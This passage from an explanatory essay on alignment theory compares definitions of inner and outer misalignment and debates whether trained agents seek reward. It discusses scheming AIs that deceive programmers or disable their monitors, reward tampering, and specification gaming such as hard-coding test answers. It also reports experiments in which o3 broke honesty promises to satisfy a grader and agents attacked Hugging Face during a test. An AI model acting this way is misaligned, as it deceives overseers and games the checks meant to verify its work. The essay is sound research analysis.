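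Another commenter on the essay argued more broadly that most loss functions make no sense outside the type of data they are defined on, so perfect generalization doesn't exist and misgeneralization is ill-defined. For example, "predict the next token in this human-generated text" applies only as far as humans generate text. This seems right about text that no human would ever write, where "the next token" has no correct value. But it is wrong about a newspaper article published after training, which has a next word whether or not the model has seen it, and about the moved coin.

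Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, defended the term "misgeneralization" without appealing to the reward's value. He uses "generalization" as a neutral description of what an agent does in new situations after receiving rewards in old ones. "Mis" then means that the behavior is wrong by the programmer's standards, just as she might say that her software did the wrong thing. Another participant thought the word still suggested that a natural, correct generalization exists, and proposed "malgeneralization" for an outcome that someone merely dislikes. Both usages judge behavior by the programmer's intention instead of the reward, so the objective can leave some situations undefined as long as her intention covers them.

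### Definitions based on training feedback

Shah later proposed a way to classify failures without asking what reward an AI would have received in a new situation. If the feedback on the actual training data was bad, the failure is outer misalignment. If that feedback was good but the model still behaved badly in new situations, the failure is inner misalignment.

To answer them, we have to define good feedback. If it means rewarding good outputs and not bad ones, both of Shah's stories about pull requests are inner misalignment, because the programmers approved only useful code during training. If it means rewarding good outputs that the AI chose *for the right reasons*, the story that includes the AI's plans for a takeover becomes outer misalignment, because the programmers rewarded useful code that the AI wrote to trick them, and the story that leaves out the AI's reasons becomes ambiguous.

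Some counterfactuals remain, because engineers judging the feedback in a training situation may need to know what reward the AI would have received for another action there. Shah's example is a pull request that leaves out a requested feature to avoid a security vulnerability. But this gap is much smaller than the one left by a human farm, because the programmers were present in the situation and knew the software.

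Shah's approach also fits the available remedies better. Engineers can improve bad feedback, and they can respond to poor generalization by training on more varied situations. Changing the rewards that a function assigns to inputs that never come up in training has no effect on the resulting model. Still, he doesn't recommend sorting failures into inner and outer, because real ones probably have a mix of causes, and nobody can say how many pieces of bad feedback turn an inner failure into an outer one. He thinks the distinction is more useful for planning. Engineers could first define good feedback, then build a process that provides it, and then search for situations in which the AI would do something bad.

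Byrnes has a similar definition for rewards that depend only on an AI's external behavior. Outer alignment fails if the AI is rewarded for doing the wrong thing or punished for doing the right thing. Inner alignment fails if the AI does the right thing for the wrong reasons and is rewarded. By this definition, both pull-request stories are cases of inner misalignment, because the programmers never rewarded behavior they didn't want.

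This definition needs a standard for behavior in training but doesn't need a reward for what happens on the farm. Byrnes limits it to rewards that depend only on behavior, because no such reward can distinguish an AI that helps sincerely from one that helps as part of a plan. A reward that is sometimes wrong would make this problem worse. If engineers could also reward an AI for its reasoning, the distinction between outer and inner alignment would serve no purpose.

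Byrnes also describes inner alignment as agreement between a learned value function's estimate of a plan and the plan's eventual reward. This works well for plans the AI carries out while its reward code is running. If the AI considers a plan and rejects it, the plan has no eventual reward, so the comparison again needs an extension. Byrnes notes that engineers might add a comment to their code saying the value function is "supposed to" predict reward, but the comment doesn't determine what the function will return off-distribution.

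### Whole policies, causes and internal goals

davidad's reframing handles gaps differently. Engineers first have to define the scoring function $J$ for everything a policy might do, and only then comes the search for a policy that scores well, which davidad calls *adequate policy learning*. The definition therefore needs more values than the others, but it makes supplying them part of the work instead of assuming that training has already done so.

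In a discussion of the proposal, a commenter asked whether $J$ would have to detect an AI that only pretends to be aligned. davidad answered that it wouldn't need a special test for deception, because a deceptive policy that is bad must do something bad on some trajectory, and $J$ can penalize that. The commenter thought it extremely likely that some policies would find cases where $J$ wrongly gives a good score. davidad agreed that this was possible for most choices of $J$ and classed it as a failure to specify the reward. A gap in the objective becomes an error in $J$. This makes such failures easier to classify, but the commenter considered it hopelessly difficult to define the environment in enough detail, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so for an AI that acts in the whole world.

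Ngo later offered several definitions and encouraged researchers to switch between them. Under the simplest, a policy has an inner alignment failure if it competently does something undesirable in a new environment and the original reward function gives that behavior low reward. Ngo thinks this works when the environments are similar, such as playing Go against a program and then against a person, or when the reward is general enough, as human evaluations may be. After a large change in environment, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward, even for human evaluators, and the distinction between inner and outer alignment failures becomes less clear.

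Ngo's next definition therefore classifies misbehavior by its cause. The trained policy depends on the rewards it received and on its inductive biases, so identifying the cause doesn't require an extension. A failure is outer if incorrect training rewards were the main cause, and inner if inductive biases were. Ngo suggests measuring this by how much engineers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the failure. If correcting a few data points would have been enough, the failure is clearly outer.

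In the red-door mazes, the rewards were already correct, and no other rewards for the same runs would have taught the agent to prefer doors to red things, so the failure is inner. The same is true of CoinRun, where the coin and the wall were always together. Engineers could have fixed both failures by changing the mazes or levels, but that doesn't count as a change of rewards under Ngo's measure. Shah considers looking for the main cause an improvement, but hard to make precise because many failures have no single root cause. Someone must still decide whether the agent misbehaved before applying the definition, and the answer isn't obvious when an agent goes to a yellow gem.

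Ngo prefers to define alignment in terms of a policy's internal representations. A goal is a representation of some feature of outcomes that correlates strongly with how highly the policy values those outcomes. It is a *final* goal if the correlation remains after controlling for other features, so that the policy values the feature for its own sake. A policy is misaligned if its final goals correlate poorly with human preferences, and a policy with no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. As evidence that networks can represent outcomes, Ngo cites DeepMind's finding that an agent for the video game Quake III has neurons that respond when an opponent takes its flag.

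Ngo's definition doesn't use the training objective to decide whether a policy is misaligned. Ngo considers training rewards only afterwards, to ask whether different rewards could have prevented the misaligned goal. Applying the definition requires engineers to identify a network's goals, which is much harder than running reward code. The definition also inherits any gaps in human preferences instead of any gaps in the objective.

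### Verdicts on three failures

The table applies these definitions to three cases. In the maze, the agent goes to a red ball and ignores a blue door. The designers wanted it to reach doors, but the only remaining record is the list of training rewards. In CoinRun, the agent runs past the coin to the wall. In the pull-request case, the AI builds its farm after training on correct feedback, and nobody knows its reasons.

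| Definition | What it presupposes | Red-door maze | CoinRun | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2020 | A reward value in every situation the model meets or could have reached instead | No verdict until someone chooses an extension | Failure of objective robustness, and of inner alignment if the agent is a mesa-optimizer | Depends on the counterfactual |
| Wentworth, first version | Reward values in training, and what the designers want afterwards | Outer | Outer | Outer |
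| Langosco and colleagues, and Ngo's simplest definition | A reward value for what the agent does in the new environment | No verdict without the reward code | Goal misgeneralization | Misgeneralization if the programmers would have rejected the code, misspecification if they would have merged it |
| Shah, feedback on outputs | A standard for good outputs in training, and a judgment that the later behavior is bad | Inner | Inner | Inner |
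| Shah, feedback on outputs and reasons | The same, and knowledge of the model's reasons in training | Outer if the agent was already seeking red things, otherwise inner | Outer if the agent was already ignoring the coin, otherwise inner | Ambiguous |
| Byrnes | A reward that depends only on behavior, and the designers' intention for behavior in training | Inner | Inner | Inner |
| davidad | A function that scores every policy in every situation | No verdict until someone defines the function | Inadequate policy learning | Depends on the function |
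| Ngo, by cause | A judgment that the behavior is bad, and an estimate of what other training rewards would have done | Inner | Inner | Inner if no small change to the rewards would have prevented it |
| Ngo, by internal goals | Goals that engineers can identify in the network, and human preferences about outcomes | Depends on what the network represents | Depends on what the network represents | Depends on what the network represents |

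## The view that reward is not a goal to be matched

Most of these definitions treat the training objective as something a trained model should match. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 essay that this view misunderstands the role of reward. If he is right, the objective's implications for a blue door or a yellow gem matter much less, because engineers never needed the agent to match the objective in those cases.

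### Three claims about reward

Turner now divides his argument into three claims:

1. Reward is not, by definition, what a trained agent optimizes.
2. In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
3. Reinforcement learning will not produce systems that primarily seek reward.

Turner considers invalid the common inference that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects agents for high reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce people who pursue genetic fitness. Selecting for one thing selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies it. In the red-door mazes, training favors agents that seek doors or red things just as much as agents that seek reward, so "get reward" is just one of the objectives that fit the training record.

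Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the algorithm tries every possibility. Turner imagines someone for whom drugs on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding. An algorithm that met the theorems' conditions would eventually send that person there. Real agents never try most of the actions available to them, and one that tried them all would soon destroy itself.

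The claim that reward functions don't represent goals is based on what reward does during training. A utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, whereas a reward in a policy-gradient method only determines how strongly training reinforces the preceding actions. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", and says reward "chisels" patterns of thought into a network. For example, a trainer might reward a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it.

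Turner builds on this account to predict that trained systems won't primarily seek reward. Early in training, the robot's computations are about trash and cans, so the button strengthens those computations. By the time the robot understands the button, it already cares about putting trash away. It can also foresee that pressing the button would make it care about pressing buttons and leave the trash on the floor, so it doesn't press it. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without the task being done to having the task done without reward. He expected trained agents to have at most a weaker, secondary interest in reward.

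He limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it earns, without learning a model of the environment. He also accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximizer, would seek reward.

The claim about definitions seems right, and few of Turner's critics dispute it. Hubinger replied that *Risks from Learned Optimization* already said explicitly that nobody knows how to train an agent to optimize a specified reward. One of his co-authors added that whether to call the criterion for reinforcement an "objective" is only a matter of terminology.

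The claim that reward is not a goal is weaker than it looks, because a reward function can describe what the designers want even if reward works by scaling updates. CoinRun's reward of 10 points for the coin did both. It trained the agent, and it gave Langosco and colleagues a way to score the agent after they moved the coin. Turner's qualifier "in realistic settings" allows for such cases, and he accepts that engineers can simply reward a chess program for winning.

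### The case against inner and outer alignment

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner applies this account to a common plan for building safe AI. Engineers capture what people want in a loss function, train an AI on that function, and make sure that the AI cares only about that function. Turner thinks that every step is unnecessary, and that writing the function and getting the AI to adopt it are both extremely hard.

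Suppose the function estimates how many diamonds a very smart person would expect a plan to produce. An AI that cares only about this estimate has no reason to prefer a plan that works to one that fools the person into expecting as many diamonds. The function therefore has to be right about every plan the AI can think of. Turner is 95 percent confident that any such function will give high scores to some inputs for reasons unrelated to what its designers wanted to grade. An AI that cared about diamonds would have no reason to look for those inputs.

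A function that is safe to maximize needs correct values far outside the training distribution, but Turner denies that engineers need such a function. He thinks the score given to a plan for a high-tech factory, for example, probably doesn't matter, because by the time an AI can design such a factory, it might be able to set its own learning rate to zero or supply its own rewards. He thinks engineers should concentrate on the rewards given early and midway through training, because these form the AI's motivations.

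A reward doesn't have to describe the final goal, just as, in Turner's analogy, a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. A dog trainer may give a treat when the dog lifts its front paws, as a step toward teaching it to stand on its hind legs. The treats work even though lifting the paws isn't the trainer's final goal.

Turner also argues that human values did not develop by matching a reward. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade isn't trying to activate his brain's reward circuitry. People who do optimize that circuitry can end up badly. One patient with an electrode in her thalamus spent whole days stimulating herself and neglected her family and hygiene. He concludes that human values are inner alignment failures relative to the brain's reward system, and that people trying to eliminate such failures in AI are ruling out the only process known to have produced human values.

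Turner gives this evidence about one bit of weight, enough to double the odds in favor of his view, but even that may be too much. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected to the comparison with humans in Turner's 2022 essay because brains do much more than search for behavior that earns reward. For example, fear of death and the wish for one's children to succeed don't seem to come entirely from reinforcement.

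Turner proposes instead learning which rewards produce which motivations, though he admits that nobody yet understands this well. In Shah's analogy, the view that training optimizes a model for reward is like Newtonian mechanics, and the view that each reward updates the model is like quantum mechanics. The second view is more accurate but harder to reason with.

### Rewards that no model received

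The commenter who told Shah that engineers can simply ask evaluators about new situations also objected to using the evaluators' answer to decide whether a failure was inner or outer misalignment. The commenter called this "nonsensical" because the answer would have had no influence on the trained model. Shah agreed that this was another good reason to be skeptical of such classifications.

The objection assumes that a reward never given in training didn't shape the model, and that only something that shaped the model can be used to classify its failures. The first assumption is usually true, because two reward functions that give the same rewards wherever the agent goes during training produce identical models. Whether the second is true depends on what the classification is for.

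To explain or prevent a failure, engineers need to find something that affected the outcome. If training never includes lava, changing the reward for lava from +100 to −100 produces the same robot. The term "outer misalignment" is therefore misleading when it suggests, as it often does, that the +100 is to blame for the robot's behavior.

A standard for judging whether a model failed doesn't have to be a cause of the model's behavior. The CoinRun code, for example, still provided such a standard when the coin was moved. The causal objection therefore applies to explaining failures by rewards that weren't used in training, but not to scoring behavior with those rewards.

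The assumption about shaping is false for some systems, because they use the reward rule while choosing what to do. A chess program that searches ahead can apply the rules for winning to positions that never came up in training. A language model that finds the script that grades it can act on what the script would reward, even in cases where it has never received a reward.

### Whether trained agents can plan toward reward

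The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, using DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero as an example. AlphaZero searches a tree of possible moves, and a neural network estimates the value of the positions it reaches. A deep enough search reaches finished games, whose results correct the network's estimates. Gwern compares the network to a cache that saves the search from repeating work. Similar programs are known for sacrificing pieces or territory while ahead to make victory more certain, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

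Turner replied that AlphaZero gets most of its strength from a learned evaluator, not from searching on the reward directly, so the system as a whole may be optimizing something that merely accompanied reward in the past. Turner's description fits positions that the network misjudges and the search cannot resolve, while Gwern's fits better as the search deepens. But the search can correct the network only because chess has exact rules for who has won, and a robot planning in a house has no such rules to check its plans against.

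Such a robot would instead judge plans by a learned value function, as in Byrnes's account of inner alignment. He expects this function to predict reward fairly accurately in familiar situations and probably not in others, so even an agent that plans might not plan toward reward. A programmer's comment in the code that the function is "supposed to" predict reward doesn't change that, but it does explain why she wrote the update rule as she did and gives her a basis for calling some of the function's outputs errors.

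Gwern also gave an example in which a model-free algorithm produces an agent that tracks reward. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward more often. A simple network with no inputs, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the better lever, say the left one. If someone swaps the levers' reward rates after training ends, the network keeps pulling the left one. But a recurrent network, which has a memory, can receive its past rewards as input and train with the same algorithm on levers whose rates occasionally swap. If the rates swap after training ends, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches, even though its parameters no longer change.

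For example, the good lever might give a reward 80 percent of the time and the bad one 20 percent. If there is a 1 percent chance that the levers have just swapped, the odds of a swap are 1 to 99. An unrewarded pull of the lever that was good is four times as likely if the levers have swapped as if they haven't. After three such pulls in a row the odds are 64 to 99, and after four they are 256 to 99, so a well-trained network should change levers at about that point.

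This shows that a trained agent can pursue reward even if the algorithm that trained it doesn't plan. It is weaker evidence about what agents will usually do, because this agent sees its rewards and has no other task. Its behavior doesn't show whether it would give up reward to finish a task.

Christiano mainly replied that he expects a sophisticated system that chooses actions for their expected reward to outperform one that tries to complete the task, so training should favor it over time. This advantage exists only if the actions that earn the most reward sometimes differ from those that best complete the task. For example, if graders mistakenly reward bad work in 1 percent of episodes, a reward seeker that can tell which episodes those are will earn more than a model that tries to complete the task. Christiano considers it an extremely strong assumption that reward and task success always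 agree.

Another commenter replied that an agent might come to value the task from its first few examples, when doing the task also earns reward. Once it understands its situation, it may avoid experiences that would change its values, as people avoid addictive drugs. This could happen, but only if the agent understood its situation before training corrected its preference for the task.

### What Turner kept and what he withdrew

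After language models became known for cheating on tests, people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. In a later essay, he distinguished two behaviors that are both called "reward hacking". In *reward optimization*, an AI tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting its reward function. In *specification gaming*, it finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, for instance by writing the expected test answers into a program. Turner says that almost all the observed cases are specification gaming, which his 2022 essay was not about.

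Turner still holds that reward is not by definition an agent's target and that realistic reward functions don't represent goals. He also thinks the evidence so far supports his prediction about trained systems, but he has withdrawn one argument for it. He had assumed that agents know nothing about reward early in training, and so reward could strengthen only their thoughts about other things. Language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they can think about it from the start, and by his own account of reward, training can strengthen those thoughts.

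Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. A model may have learned from its training text what reward is and that smart AIs always seek it, and then behave that way itself. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer unless someone deliberately trains for it.

As evidence, Turner cites Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment that tried to lead Claude step by step toward modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in well under 1 percent of trials, which is good evidence that tampering was rare in that setting, even with training that encouraged it. But Turner also counts choosing ordinary actions because they earn reward as reward optimization, and he says that nobody has experimental data on that. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it chooses actions for that reason either. If it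 writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a pattern from texts about AI, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake.

Turner has also specified what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show that, after standard reinforcement learning, a system chooses reward over task completion more than 70 percent of the time across diverse tasks and also tries to influence the reward signal. The second condition makes his prediction harder to refute than if it used only the definition of a reward optimizer, which a model could meet without tampering with the signal.

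### Several motives behind the same behavior

The *behavioral selection model*, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, helps explain why the dispute is hard to settle by watching models in training. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that an AI's behavior comes from *cognitive patterns* inside it, and that training keeps or removes these patterns depending on the actions they lead to. To predict which patterns will still have influence after training, researchers trace the consequences of those actions and identify the patterns that contribute most to their own selection.

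The model includes three main possibilities. *Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or want something closely tied to selection, such as reward. *Schemers* want something else in the long term and seek selection to gain the power to get it. *Kludges* are collections of narrower aims that happened to earn high reward in training, such as flattering the user or passing particular tests. Turner's robot that simply cares about trash would be closest to a kludge.

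If there is a single best way to behave in training, and each pattern is as good as possible at getting itself selected, all three behave the same way there. They can behave very differently afterwards. A schemer with the opportunity might disable the systems that monitor it. A capable reward seeker might find a new way to control its score, whereas a kludge probably wouldn't pursue a strategy very different from anything it did in training.

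Training can select for reward, as Christiano argues, and still produce a model that doesn't care about reward, as Turner argues. Behavior in training doesn't fully determine the model's motives, just as the rewards don't fully determine whether the objective is "reach a door" or "reach something red". But the network has some internal mechanism behind its behavior that researchers could in principle discover, whereas there may be no corresponding fact about what the rewards meant.

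The follow-up post also acknowledges that the model omits important causes. An AI's motives might change as it reflects on them, and this could be the dominant influence. Motives might also spread between AIs during deployment, as culture spreads among people.

### Tests of reward-seeking

The clearest way to distinguish a model's motives is to change what it believes about its grader and see whether its behavior changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

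When the prompt stated the grader's preferences, models sometimes recognized this as a test and sided with the user for that reason. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied, for example, that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. If a model's behavior depends on what it thinks the grader rewards, the two copies should act differently.

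In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to complete a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards task completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version had broken its promise at nearly the same high rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about task completion did not create the behavior. The documents about honesty stopped most of it, which suggests that the late version's honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted.

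Højmark and colleagues found a similar but less uniform trend when they averaged results from 14 coding evaluations that tested preferences about programming style. The model increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers. Its preferences changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, so the growing effect seems specific to graders. The researchers also tested a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests. Its behavior shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

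These results make it hard to maintain that reinforcement learning leaves language models indifferent to reward. However, they don't meet Turner's conditions for proving him wrong, because following a grader's preferences isn't tampering with the reward signal. In the promise test, satisfying the grader also conflicts with honesty rather than with completing the task. One transcript comes closer to the choice in Turner's definition. A user asked for an odd number, and the model gave an even one after seeing that the grader rewarded even numbers. But Højmark and colleagues describe their transcripts as cherry-picked, and their method does not distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else.

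The same difficulty arises outside such experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

A model that does seek reward faces a version of the problem with blue doors. Højmark and colleagues point out that where there is no grader, the approval the model seeks is undefined. The model might act as though an imaginary grader were watching, look for a real one, or fall back on other habits. Each would extend its goal differently, so even if a model adopted reward as its goal, that would not settle what the training objective implies in new situations.

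### Judging behavior without matching reward

Turner's critique is strongest against the idea that an agent should adopt its training objective as its own goal. An agent that heads for blue doors because it wants to leave the maze is doing what its designers hoped for, even if it has no interest in reward. davidad agrees that a model can behave well without containing an optimizer for the outer objective, and that containing one wouldn't guarantee good behavior. But davidad thinks a function that scores whole policies is useful. A policy can score well on such a function without pursuing it.

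If the agent's goal doesn't have to match the reward function, engineers can choose rewards for their effect on the agent, including rewards for steps they don't value in themselves. They don't have to work out what a list of ones and zeros implies about blue doors. A gap in the reward function far from the training data is harmless as long as nobody uses the function there.

The designers still have to find out whether training gave them the agent they wanted, which means putting it in a maze with a blue door and a red ball and deciding which choice would be right. Turner's own advice about AIs that are supposed to make diamonds is to "make them care about diamonds". Following it requires knowing what counts as a diamond outside the training examples, such as whether a laboratory-grown stone does. That depends on what the designers mean by the word and what they want the stones for. They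 may have had no view about the yellow gem and the red line. Rejecting reward as the standard doesn't supply another one, so they would have to decide what they want the agent to do in that case.
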